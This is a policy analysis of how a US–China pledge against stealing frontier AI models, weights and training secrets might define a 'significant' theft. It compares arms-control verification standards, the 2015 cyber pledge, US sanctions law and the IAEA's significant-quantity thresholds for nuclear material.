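# What counts as a significant theft of frontier AI technology

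## What a promise not to steal AI would have to settle

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems that exist at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models at great expense, and rival companies, criminals and foreign governments all have reasons to steal from them. A no-theft pledge is a state's commitment not to steal, or knowingly support the theft of, another country's commercial AI technology. No two governments appear to have made such a pledge about AI in particular, although in 2015 the United States and China promised each other to refrain from cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Anyone drafting a no-theft pledge would have to decide which thefts are significant, meaning large enough in their effects to count as a serious breach.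 Thefts could range from those that give a foreign government abilities it had no other way to get to those that give it only what it could already download for free.

### What a thief could take

Developers train a model by running a program that works through a huge body of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts that data well. Further rounds of training enable it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Customers usually send the model questions over the internet and get answers back, without receiving the model itself.

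The weights of a current model are the numbers it learned in training, which the developer stores as a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see how it is used, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. An older checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training or from an earlier version. It can be run and retrained in the same way, but it only has the capabilities the developer had reached when it saved the copy, which competitors may have since surpassed.

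Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. An engineer can take one by memorizing it, but the thief still needs chips, data and skilled staff to turn it into a model. Training data includes the text, code, worked problems and graded answers a model learns from. Much of it comes from the open web, so the part most worth stealing is what the developer paid specialists to write.

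A rival can also copy capabilities from a model by sending it a great many questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. This requires accounts rather than a break-in, and companies and governments dispute whether it is theft when the provider's rules forbid it.

### A breach in law and a breach that changes the balance

Small losses of AI technology happen all the time. Engineers take know-how to new employers, contractors misplace files, and customers train small models on the outputs of large ones. If a pledge counted every such leak as a serious breach, somebody would break it every day, and the injured government would have to protest daily or ignore breaches until nobody took the pledge seriously. If it counted only disasters, such as the theft of a model that then shut down a power grid, a state could take almost anything without breaking it.

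Arms-control negotiators have dealt with a version of this problem. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Senate's 1988 debate on the treaty was partly about whether the United States could catch Soviet cheating. Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, gave senators a standard for "effective verification". If the other side moved beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to be able to detect the violation in time to respond effectively and deny the other side the benefit of it.

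The INF limit was zero, so a single hidden missile would have been a breach in law, even under Nitze's standard. That standard used a violation's effect on the military balance to set how good the monitoring had to be and, by implication, which violations called for a response in kind. A breach in law may have no military effect. For example, the Soviet Union's radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by its location, as Moscow conceded in 1989, but the Soviets never finished it and it never affected the military balance. In AI, a company that hires away a rival's best researchers may also gain more than a thief would, without breaking any pledge.

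A threshold also gives states a reason to cheat just below it. When the Senate took up the START treaty on long-range weapons in 1992, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's standard and added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations. This matters for AI because a state could steal a dataset, then an old checkpoint, then a training method, without any single theft being serious enough to justify a crisis.

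Nitze's standard only partly applies to AI theft. Inspectors could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may learn of the theft late or never, and no inspector could confirm that the thief had deleted every copy. Denying the thief the benefit then means making the stolen item obsolete sooner, or repairing the systems it could be used to attack. Both take time, so it matters how long the thief's advantage would last.

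### Uplift, shelf life and baseline

Three questions help apply Nitze's phrase to a particular theft. The first is how much the thief can do with the stolen item that it could not have done without it, which is the uplift. The second is how long that advantage lasts before others match the item, publish it or supersede it, which is its shelf life. The third is what the thief would have had anyway, which is the baseline for measuring the other two.

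A hypothetical case shows how much the answers can vary. Suppose capability is measured on a single scale and every developer gains one point a month. Country A's best model, which it has not released, scores 100. The best open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, scores 95, and Country B's best model scores 92. B's spies take three things from A: the newest weights, a checkpoint that scores 94, and a secret training method. B needs four months to put the method to use. After that, B's models score five points higher than they otherwise would have, until other developers work out the method a year later.

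Multiplying the average lead in points by its length in months allows a large, brief advantage to be compared with a small, lasting one. The newest weights start five points above the open-weight model, and that lead shrinks steadily to zero over five months, so the advantage is 5 × 5 ÷ 2, or 12.5 point-months.

| Stolen item | Against the best open-weight model (95) | Against B's own best model (92) |
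|---|---|---|
| Newest weights (100) | 5 points, gone in 5 months: 12.5 point-months | 8 points, gone in 8 months: 32 point-months |
| Older checkpoint (94) | No advantage | 2 points, gone in 2 months: 2 point-months |
| Training method (+5) | 2 points for 12 months: 24 point-months | 5 points for 12 months: 60 point-months |

Stealing the older checkpoint gains B nothing if B could have downloaded a better model, although the theft is just as illegal. Stealing the training method gains B more in total than stealing the newest weights on either baseline, though it never gives B as large a lead at any one time. The choice of baseline changes the measured size of both larger thefts by more than a factor of two. The open-weight column seems fairer, since B could have used that model lawfully, but the injured government will be tempted to use the other column because it makes the thefts look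 larger, and the accused government will have the opposite incentive.

The ranking can reverse if some points matter more than others. Suppose a model scoring 98 can find dangerous flaws in other people's software without help. Open-weight models will reach 98 in three months, so for three months the stolen weights give B an ability that nobody else outside A has. The training method doesn't give B that advantage, because B can't use it until month four, when anyone can download a model that scores 99.

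The American developer Anthropic drew a similar line in April 2026, when it announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic shared the model with a group that grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that its chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Because a thief in China had no lawful access to the model, they would have gained more that spring from stealing its weights than from stealing those of a model on general sale.

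The arithmetic leaves out any improvements B makes after the theft. B could train the stolen model past 100, or use it to write code for B's next model, and the advantage would then last longer than the five months in the table. How much longer it would last is one of the harder things to estimate in any real case.

### Where the diplomacy stands

The US–China dialogue on AI, which has had one false start, is the nearest thing to a forum for such a pledge. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and according to MacCarthy and Schonander the discussion drifted to politics and trade. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

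President Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "nonstate actors" from getting hold of the models. Such a protocol would address theft by third parties, but it would not bar either government from stealing the other's models.

The first session took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations, China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Afterwards Bessent said he wanted to discuss the risks from runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. After Xi's state visit that month, both governments published short texts, and ChinaTechNews'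 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the operative sentences. The texts provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another round of talks in November and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. They differ mainly in vocabulary, with the White House now calling the technology "super intelligence".

In a speech on the 10th, Bessent described the November agenda as sharing best practices for testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and the incident channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi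 calls for coordination against safety risks and for lasting human control.

The American accounts went further, but only in spoken remarks. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would make "joint guardrails" and gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the presidents had not discussed spying allegations around the American chip designer Nvidia, which China's foreign ministry calls groundless. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding.

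No reported text from September or November contains a promise about model theft. US and Chinese officials had scheduled their next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of that round. Trump and Xi were by then days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

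Paul Triolo, an industry analyst who follows Chinese technology policy, thinks the dialogue could become a way to manage crises, in which the two governments agree on red lines. His proposed red lines cover model theft, AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase. They want specialists from both sides to share their methods for assessing and reducing risk, without trading concessions. Red lines might follow, but only once confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust.

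MacCarthy and Schonander's model for any understanding is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each country announced a restraint it wanted for its own reasons. A no-theft pledge fits that model badly. A country that is behind could gain from stealing, so it would probably want something in exchange for stopping, and they would keep the obvious things to offer, advanced chips and access to American models, out of these talks. A promise by each government to help keep its own companies' models out of criminals' hands would fit much better, though it would not cover theft by states.

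*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis by the China centre of the New York-based Asia Society, gives two further reasons for caution. American complaints about Chinese hacking, distillation of American models and older thefts of intellectual property make cyber matters especially sensitive. It suggests the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as an easier early topic. It also argues that neither government has an institution with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but cannot regulate them, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. China has no clearly empowered evaluator. Settling a dispute over whether a theft was significant would require such an institution on each side, to test what the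 stolen model can do and what the thief could have done without it.

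## How the 2015 US–China pledge and later texts define serious theft

The closest existing equivalent to a no-theft pledge is the commitment Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015. It followed sixteen months of American pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. In April 2015 Obama gave the Treasury power to sanction hackers abroad. By late summer, a few weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, newspapers were reporting that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

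### The Obama–Xi commitment

The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), a fact sheet from the last day of the visit, records the two countries' agreement that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The pledge covers trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only if the thief acts "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

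Most of those words narrow the promise. It binds governments, so a company that hacks a rival on its own initiative doesn't break it unless officials knowingly helped. It covers theft through computers, so it doesn't apply when a foreign ministry pays an engineer to carry a design out of the building. But it sets no minimum size, so a government that hacks a toy maker's price list to help a domestic toy maker breaks it as fully as one that hacks jet engine plans.

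China's own list of results, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), contains the same sentence and, in a passage on technology trade, a broader one. In the broader sentence, both countries affirm that states "should not conduct or knowingly support misappropriation of intellectual property" to give their companies an advantage. It doesn't mention computers, so it would cover the bribed engineer. But "should not" is weaker than "will", and officials and commentators have mostly discussed the narrower sentence.

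The intent test exists to protect ordinary spying. At the press conference, Obama said that the US government "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain", according to the American Presidency Project's archive of presidential documents. He did not say that it refrains from stealing foreign companies' secrets for military or intelligence purposes, and neither president offered to give that up.

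This exemption is very large for AI, because a company could sell access to stolen weights and a military hacking unit could use the same weights to look for flaws in another country's power grid. The 2015 wording prohibits only the theft for the company. A spy service could steal a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos and keep it for its own operations without breaking the pledge, although the victim's government would probably fear this kind of theft most.

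The two governments also gave nobody the job of deciding, in a disputed case, why a thief had taken a file or what it was worth. They set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue, which was to meet twice a year and review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity.

### Fewer intrusions after the pledge

The best-known evidence on whether China kept its promise comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American network security company FireEye. FireEye reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or working for Chinese state interests. It found 262 network break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

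FireEye documented more than 70 Chinese intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). It had tracked about 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, and in the nine months after the pledge it saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers had concluded that Beijing "appears to be abiding" by its promise.

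FireEye gave the pledge much less credit. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's visit. FireEye attributed it to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American indictments and sanctions threats, and treated the agreement as one event in a longer change.

Whatever caused the fall, the count is a poor measure of what China was still taking, because FireEye counted a compromise whenever an intruder got into a network from outside, whether or not anything left it. FireEye described ten intrusions or clusters of intrusions into companies between late 2015 and mid-2016. It did not report seeing technical files leave the network in any of them, though in two cases the hackers had gathered files, apparently to send them out. A break-in that yielded nothing would have added as much to the total as one that yielded a complete product design.

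The average value stolen per intrusion can also change. FireEye described the threat in 2016 as "less voluminous but more focused, calculated, and still successful". Suppose a state breaks into 70 companies in one month and takes something worth $1 million from each. Two years later, it breaks into four in a month and takes something worth $50 million from each. The number of intrusions has fallen by 94%, but the total value stolen has risen from $70 million to $200 million. Theft of frontier AI is prone to this kind of concentration because only a handful of companies hold the most capable weights.

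FireEye's figures also depended on what it could see, mainly its own customers' networks. Hackers who took more care to avoid detection would have lowered the count without stealing any less. One group did replace its tools after a report exposed them, though others carried on as before.

Even a complete count of thefts would not have shown whether China was complying, because compliance depends on the motive for each theft. FireEye often saw hackers take data, such as navigation technology, that could serve military, security and economic ends equally well. It wrote that it could classify such thefts with confidence only after seeing what the thief eventually did with the data. Outside observers almost never see that, and the motive would be even harder to judge for a general-purpose AI model than for navigation technology.

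American officials eventually concluded that China had broken the 2015 pledge. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals, whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, with hacking technology service providers and, through them, companies in at least a dozen countries. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking violated the pledge, and Beijing denied the charges. The two governments had no agreed procedure for settling the dispute.

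### "Significant" in American sanctions law

Unlike the pledge, American sanctions law has explicitly required a theft to be serious. Executive Order 13694, which Obama signed on 1 April 2015, allows the Treasury to freeze the American property of people responsible for harmful hacking from abroad (Federal Register, 2015). As first written, it covered theft only if the hacking caused "a significant misappropriation" of money, trade secrets or personal data for commercial advantage or private gain. The hacking also had to pose, or be reasonably likely to pose, "a significant threat" to American national security, foreign policy or economic health. A separate clause covered companies abroad that received or used trade secrets they knew hackers had stolen.

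The order defines "misappropriation" broadly enough to include obtaining something "under false pretenses", which might cover a company that opens accounts under invented names to distill a model. The order doesn't define "significant". The Treasury secretary decides in each case, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of state.

In January 2025, four days before leaving office, President Joe Biden loosened both requirements. Under his Executive Order 14144 (Federal Register, 2025), any misappropriation qualifies if it contributes to "a threat". The order also replaced "trade secrets" with the broader "intellectual property, proprietary or business confidential information". Biden cited growing threats from foreign hackers, including ransomware gangs. In June 2025 President Donald Trump limited the order to foreign persons, as *Trump Guts Biden-Era Cyber Order, Ends Sanctions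 for Domestic Hackers* (Jackson, 2025) reported. The test for theft therefore lost the word "significant", which a no-theft pledge would most need to define, after ten years in which no president had to say publicly what it meant. A president can change a domestic order alone, but changing a threshold shared with China would require both governments to agree.

The Treasury began using the order in December 2016. *Sanctions Actions Pursuant to Executive Order 13694*, a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, records that the office blocked the property of two Russian hackers, Evgeniy Bogachev and Aleksey Belan, on 29 December. The Treasury accused them of stealing money and personal data, so their cases don't show when the theft of a company's technology becomes significant.

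The *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (U.S. Congress, 2023), which Biden signed on 5 January 2023, made the harm test compulsory. The president must report periodically to Congress on foreign persons who have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, "significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans, and must then choose sanctions for them from a list. The theft must be "reasonably likely to result in" a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy, or have already contributed to one, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023). The act doesn't require hacking or a commercial motive, so it covers a bribed employee and a spy service as well as a corporate rival. Here too Congress left "significant" undefined.

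The act names no country, but the law firm Steptoe noted at the time that a press statement by the act's sponsor, Senator Chris Van Hollen, made clear that China was a main target. More than three years later, on 24 February 2026, the State Department sanctioned a Russian, Sergey Zelenyuk, under the act, along with his company Matrix LLC, which trades as Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) confirms that this was the first enforcement action under the act. The Treasury sanctioned the same targets, and four associated people and companies, under the amended Executive Order 13694.

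Operation Zero buys and resells tools for breaking into software. According to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight such tools between 2022 and 2025 from the American defence contractor that employed him, and sold them to the broker for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. Each was a "zero-day exploit", meaning that it used a flaw that had no fix. The contractor intended to sell them only to the US government and selected allies.

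The State Department repeated the statute's words about a significant threat without explaining how the case met them. Price can't have been the measure, since the tools sold for only about $160,000 each. Officials more plausibly cared about what the buyer could do with tools that no Russian customer could lawfully buy, and about how long the tools would work before someone found and fixed the flaws. Those considerations amount to uplift, baseline and shelf life, but the department published no estimate of any of them. The next official to apply the act, perhaps to stolen AI weights, will find almost no guidance in it.

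The case also shows that the harm test covers more than the 2015 wording. An insider took the tools, a private broker bought them, and American officials did not claim in their announcement that any Russian company gained a competitive advantage. If Russia had made the same promise as China, this theft would probably not have broken it.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to make technology supply chains less dependent on unfriendly suppliers. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported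 that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week.

The State Department's text of the declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), lists "goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and inputs used to produce them" as sensitive technologies. Model weights would presumably count as software and algorithmic secrets as knowledge. A technology in these categories is sensitive if hostile actors who stole or otherwise acquired it would gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories, according to Sean Tseng in The Epoch Times.

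This brings the thief's gain into the definition, so of these texts it comes closest to the idea of uplift. But the signatories specified no baseline or duration, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same technology. The definition also covers categories of technology rather than individual thefts, so "frontier model weights" could qualify even if the copy a thief took was too old to be useful.

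The declaration is an agreement among partners to protect technology from outsiders, unlike a promise between rivals not to steal. Its signatories agreed to cooperate in enforcing their separate policies and proposed five working groups, including one on AI security. They named no country, but China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings" the next day. If Washington and Beijing adapted the definition for a pledge, they would have to drop the phrase "hostile actors", because each would be using it to describe the other.

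### Intent, harm and gain compared

The table compares the pledge with the 2023 act and the declaration. The main theft clause of Executive Order 13694 combines two of the tests by requiring both a commercial or financial purpose and a threat to the United States.

| | Intent (2015 pledge) | Harm (2023 act) | Gain (2026 declaration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a theft count | The state meant to help its companies compete | It significantly threatens American security, foreign policy or the economy | Hostile actors would get a military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage |
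| Minimum size | None | "Significant", undefined | A "meaningful" advantage or "undue" leverage |
| Evidence needed | The thief's purpose | Actual or likely damage to the victim's country | What the thief could do with the item and without it |
| Who decides | Each government for itself | American officials | Each signatory under its own policies |
| What it lets through | Theft for military use | A large gain that poses little threat to the United States | Damage to the owner from which the thief gains nothing useful |

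The harm a theft does to the victim can differ greatly from the gain to others, although the two often go together because a rival's new military ability is a danger to the victim. A friendly country's intelligence service might steal an American model and get years ahead of its neighbours in analysing intercepted messages, with little effect on the United States. A vandal might ruin a company by stealing and publishing its secrets, yet give its serious competitors nothing new because they had all worked out the secrets already.

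The victim also has an incentive to overstate its harm, just as it has an incentive to prefer a baseline that makes the thief's gain look larger. Even without exaggeration, damage to a national economy is hard to isolate, because a company that loses sales after a theft may have lost them to better products.

### A stolen model that nobody uses

Suppose a state intelligence service hacks a foreign developer and copies the weights of a year-old model. The developer sells access to the model but has never released the weights. The service stores the copy and never deploys it.

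The intent test depends on why the service copied the file. If it wanted to find out how far the foreign developer had got, the copying was ordinary espionage, which the 2015 wording allows. If it meant to pass the weights to a domestic company and then changed its mind, it broke the pledge, though nobody gained. The file looks the same in either case, and because the service never used the model, investigators can't infer its purpose from the end use, as FireEye hoped to do with navigation data. They would need a defector or an intercepted message.

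Under the 2023 act, US officials would have to find a significant threat. That looks hard if the thief only stores the model, because the developer still has its weights and has lost no customers. But the statute covers reasonably likely threats as well as actual ones, and the government may discover the theft within days, before it knows whether the thief will use the model. An official could argue in good faith that the thief might retrain the weights to write malicious software. The executive order's main clause on theft probably wouldn't apply, because it requires a commercial or financial purpose. A clause Biden added in 2025 covers unauthorised access to American computers whatever the motive, but it still requires a "significant" threat.

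The gain test measures the advantage that having the item would give, whether or not the service deploys the model. In the earlier example of Countries A and B, A's best model of a year ago would score 88, twelve points below its newest. B's own best model scores 92 and the best open-weight model scores 95, so stealing A's year-old model would give B no lead over either baseline.

The old weights could still be valuable in at least two ways. Their developer might have withheld the model because of one dangerous skill, such as hacking, and a single overall score might not show that no open-weight model yet matches it there. B's engineers might also study the file without running it as a product, to learn how the developer designs its models or to look for weaknesses that its newer models share. Officials would have to check for both before calling the theft insignificant.

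Much of that checking needs no cooperation from the thief. The developer still has its own copy of the stolen model, and anyone can download the open-weight models, so an evaluator could run the same tests on both within days of discovering the theft and say roughly how large the advantage is. Using B's unreleased models as the baseline would require B to hand them over or describe them truthfully. Besides fairness, drafters have a practical reason to measure gain against what is publicly available, because the injured side could then apply the test in time to respond.

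## A nuclear precedent: the IAEA's significant quantity

The rules against the spread of nuclear weapons contain the best-known attempt to put a number on "significant". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments are not turning the material into bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections, which the agency calls safeguards. Under the model agreement, the objective of safeguards is the "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The drafters left "significant" undefined, as in the American laws on trade-secret theft. The IAEA then referred the question to an advisory group of technical experts, who proposed figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to the physicist Thomas Cochran's *Adequacy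 of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005).

### How the agency arrived at 8 kilograms

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is the amount containing 25 kg of that isotope. For low-enriched uranium, such as ordinary reactor fuel, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material much further before using it in a bomb.

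The experts had in mind a country building its first bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.1 kg of plutonium. The agency's figure of 8 kg also allows for metal lost in converting and machining it. Measured against that bomb, the allowance is about 1.9 kg, nearly a quarter of the total. The uranium figure of 25 kg assumes an implosion design, in which explosives squeeze the metal. The Hiroshima bomb used a less efficient design that fired one piece of metal into another, so it needed about 64 kg of highly enriched uranium.

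A government that diverts even 3 kg of plutonium has broken its agreement, because the IAEA's definition of diversion has no minimum. The significant quantity is the size of diversion that inspectors must be able to detect. If a plant's plutonium records are off by 8 kg or more, inspectors classify the discrepancy as a possible anomaly and look for an explanation. The threshold therefore serves the same purpose for inspectors as Nitze's phrase did for treaty monitors.

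### Why size and speed go together

Inspectors need to discover that 8 kg is missing before a state has made it into a bomb, so the IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal components. It assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the processes on substitute metals, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA used these conversion times to set goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

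| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg or 25 kg | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in pure compounds or fresh mixed fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

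The uranium figures are for the uranium-235 content. The goals apply to countries where the agency has not yet concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material. It may accept longer goals in other countries.

An inspection goal specifies both an amount of material and a period of time. Inspectors must be able to rule out that anyone took 8 kg at once during the year, or in small portions between two full stocktakes. The second check deals with the piecemeal cheating that James Baker warned the Senate about in 1992. When planning how many items to measure, inspectors use a detection probability of 90% where they want high confidence and 20% where they accept low confidence.

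The detection goals only loosely match the conversion times, and they don't match for the most dangerous material. Cochran pointed out that a state could turn plutonium metal into components in 7 to 10 days, but inspectors have a month to notice that it is missing. He thought 7 to 10 days was realistic because American scientists made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He argued that even detection within a week would leave too little time for the agency to report and for diplomats to apply pressure.

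### The objection that a bomb needs far less

The strongest criticism of the numbers came from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) called for an eightfold cut, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. They estimated that 3 kg of plutonium in the Nagasaki design would produce an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, about a twentieth of that bomb's yield, and that a skilled designer could get the same result from 1 kg. American weapons scientists had tested devices with very small cores in 1951, and much of the necessary knowledge had since become public.

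They also thought a threshold should be well below the amount needed for one bomb, because a state could divert material from several places at once. They wanted no allowance for manufacturing losses, since a bomb-maker could recover much of the lost metal.

Their example of a fuel plant shows what a lower threshold would require. If about 15 kg of plutonium a year sticks in the plant's equipment, and the operators can measure it only to within 10%, the uncertainty is 1.5 kg after one year and 7.5 kg after five. With a threshold of 8 kg, the IAEA would become seriously concerned after about five years. With a threshold of 1 kg, it would have to ask the operators to shut down and clean out the plant within the first year.

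The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, told the Wall Street Journal in 1994 that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. Cochran and Paine reprinted the article. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said, adding that they set the benchmarks. He estimated that the $68 million a year the agency spent on inspections could easily double if inspectors had to account for smaller losses. The head of the agency's safeguards department wrote to Cochran and Paine that repeated reviews, which considered cost as well as technical factors, had not justified a change.

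There were better arguments than cost for keeping the number. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, objected that sophisticated designers could manage with less material but terrorist groups might not be able to. A state that takes less than 8 kg also risks detection. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) explains that a diverter cannot know in advance whether measurement error will hide the missing material or make the loss look larger. Inspections that are too imprecise to guarantee detection might therefore still deter a state.

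The values are still in use. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Energy Department uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, so any change would mean a political fight over the budget. On this evidence, the 8 kg figure is a compromise between physics and the inspection budget. It is too high for a capable state but perhaps reasonable for an unskilled one.

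The thresholds can also exaggerate a danger. At 90% enrichment, a significant quantity is about 28 kg of uranium, which is also the critical mass (the amount that can sustain a chain reaction) with a beryllium reflector around the metal. At 20% enrichment, a significant quantity is 125 kg, but the critical mass with the same reflector is about 400 kg, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). The IAEA counts both as highly enriched, although the 20% material is much harder to use in a bomb.

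### How a copied model differs from plutonium

Plutonium-239, the isotope preferred for bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so 8 kg stolen in 1977 would still make a bomb today. A stolen model loses its advantage as other developers catch up, sometimes within months. An AI threshold written as a fixed score would soon cover models that anyone can download. The nuclear threshold has instead become too high, because bomb designs are better known and a state now needs less material.

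Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, so the IAEA relies mainly on bookkeeping. Opening stock plus deliveries minus shipments should equal closing stock, and a shortfall needs explaining. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the same check would miss the theft. The developer has to find traces of the copying in access logs or network traffic, or learn of it from an intelligence service.

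Plutonium also adds up, so the agency worries about small amounts. Four thefts of 2 kg make a significant quantity. Extra copies of the same model, however, give a thief no more capability than the first, and a second model that scores 94 doesn't help much if the thief already has one. Algorithmic secrets are more like plutonium in this respect, because engineers can often combine several improvements in one training run.

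Inspectors can weigh plutonium and measure its isotopes, but evaluators have no comparable instrument for a model. File size is a poor guide to a model's abilities, and test scores depend on which tests evaluators choose and how hard they try to draw those abilities out. Some governments have used the amount of computing that went into training as a substitute. That is easier to measure but, like the 20% line for uranium, it can mislead by grouping together things that differ greatly in danger.

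It is hard to think of a harmless reason for secretly removing 8 kg of plutonium from a civilian plant. The IAEA's agreements therefore count removal "for purposes unknown" as diversion, so inspectors don't have to prove that a government wanted a bomb. Under the 2015 US–China pledge, by contrast, investigators must establish a commercial motive. Drafters of a pledge against AI theft could borrow the nuclear wording, but a stolen model could as easily be used for customer service as for hacking, so the theft alone would be weaker evidence of danger. They would also have to persuade both governments to give up the 2015 pledge's exemption for ordinary spying.

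The IAEA's significant quantity is based on a country with no bomb. A state able to steal a frontier AI model probably has good models already, and how much the theft adds depends on how good those are, so no single threshold would suit every thief.

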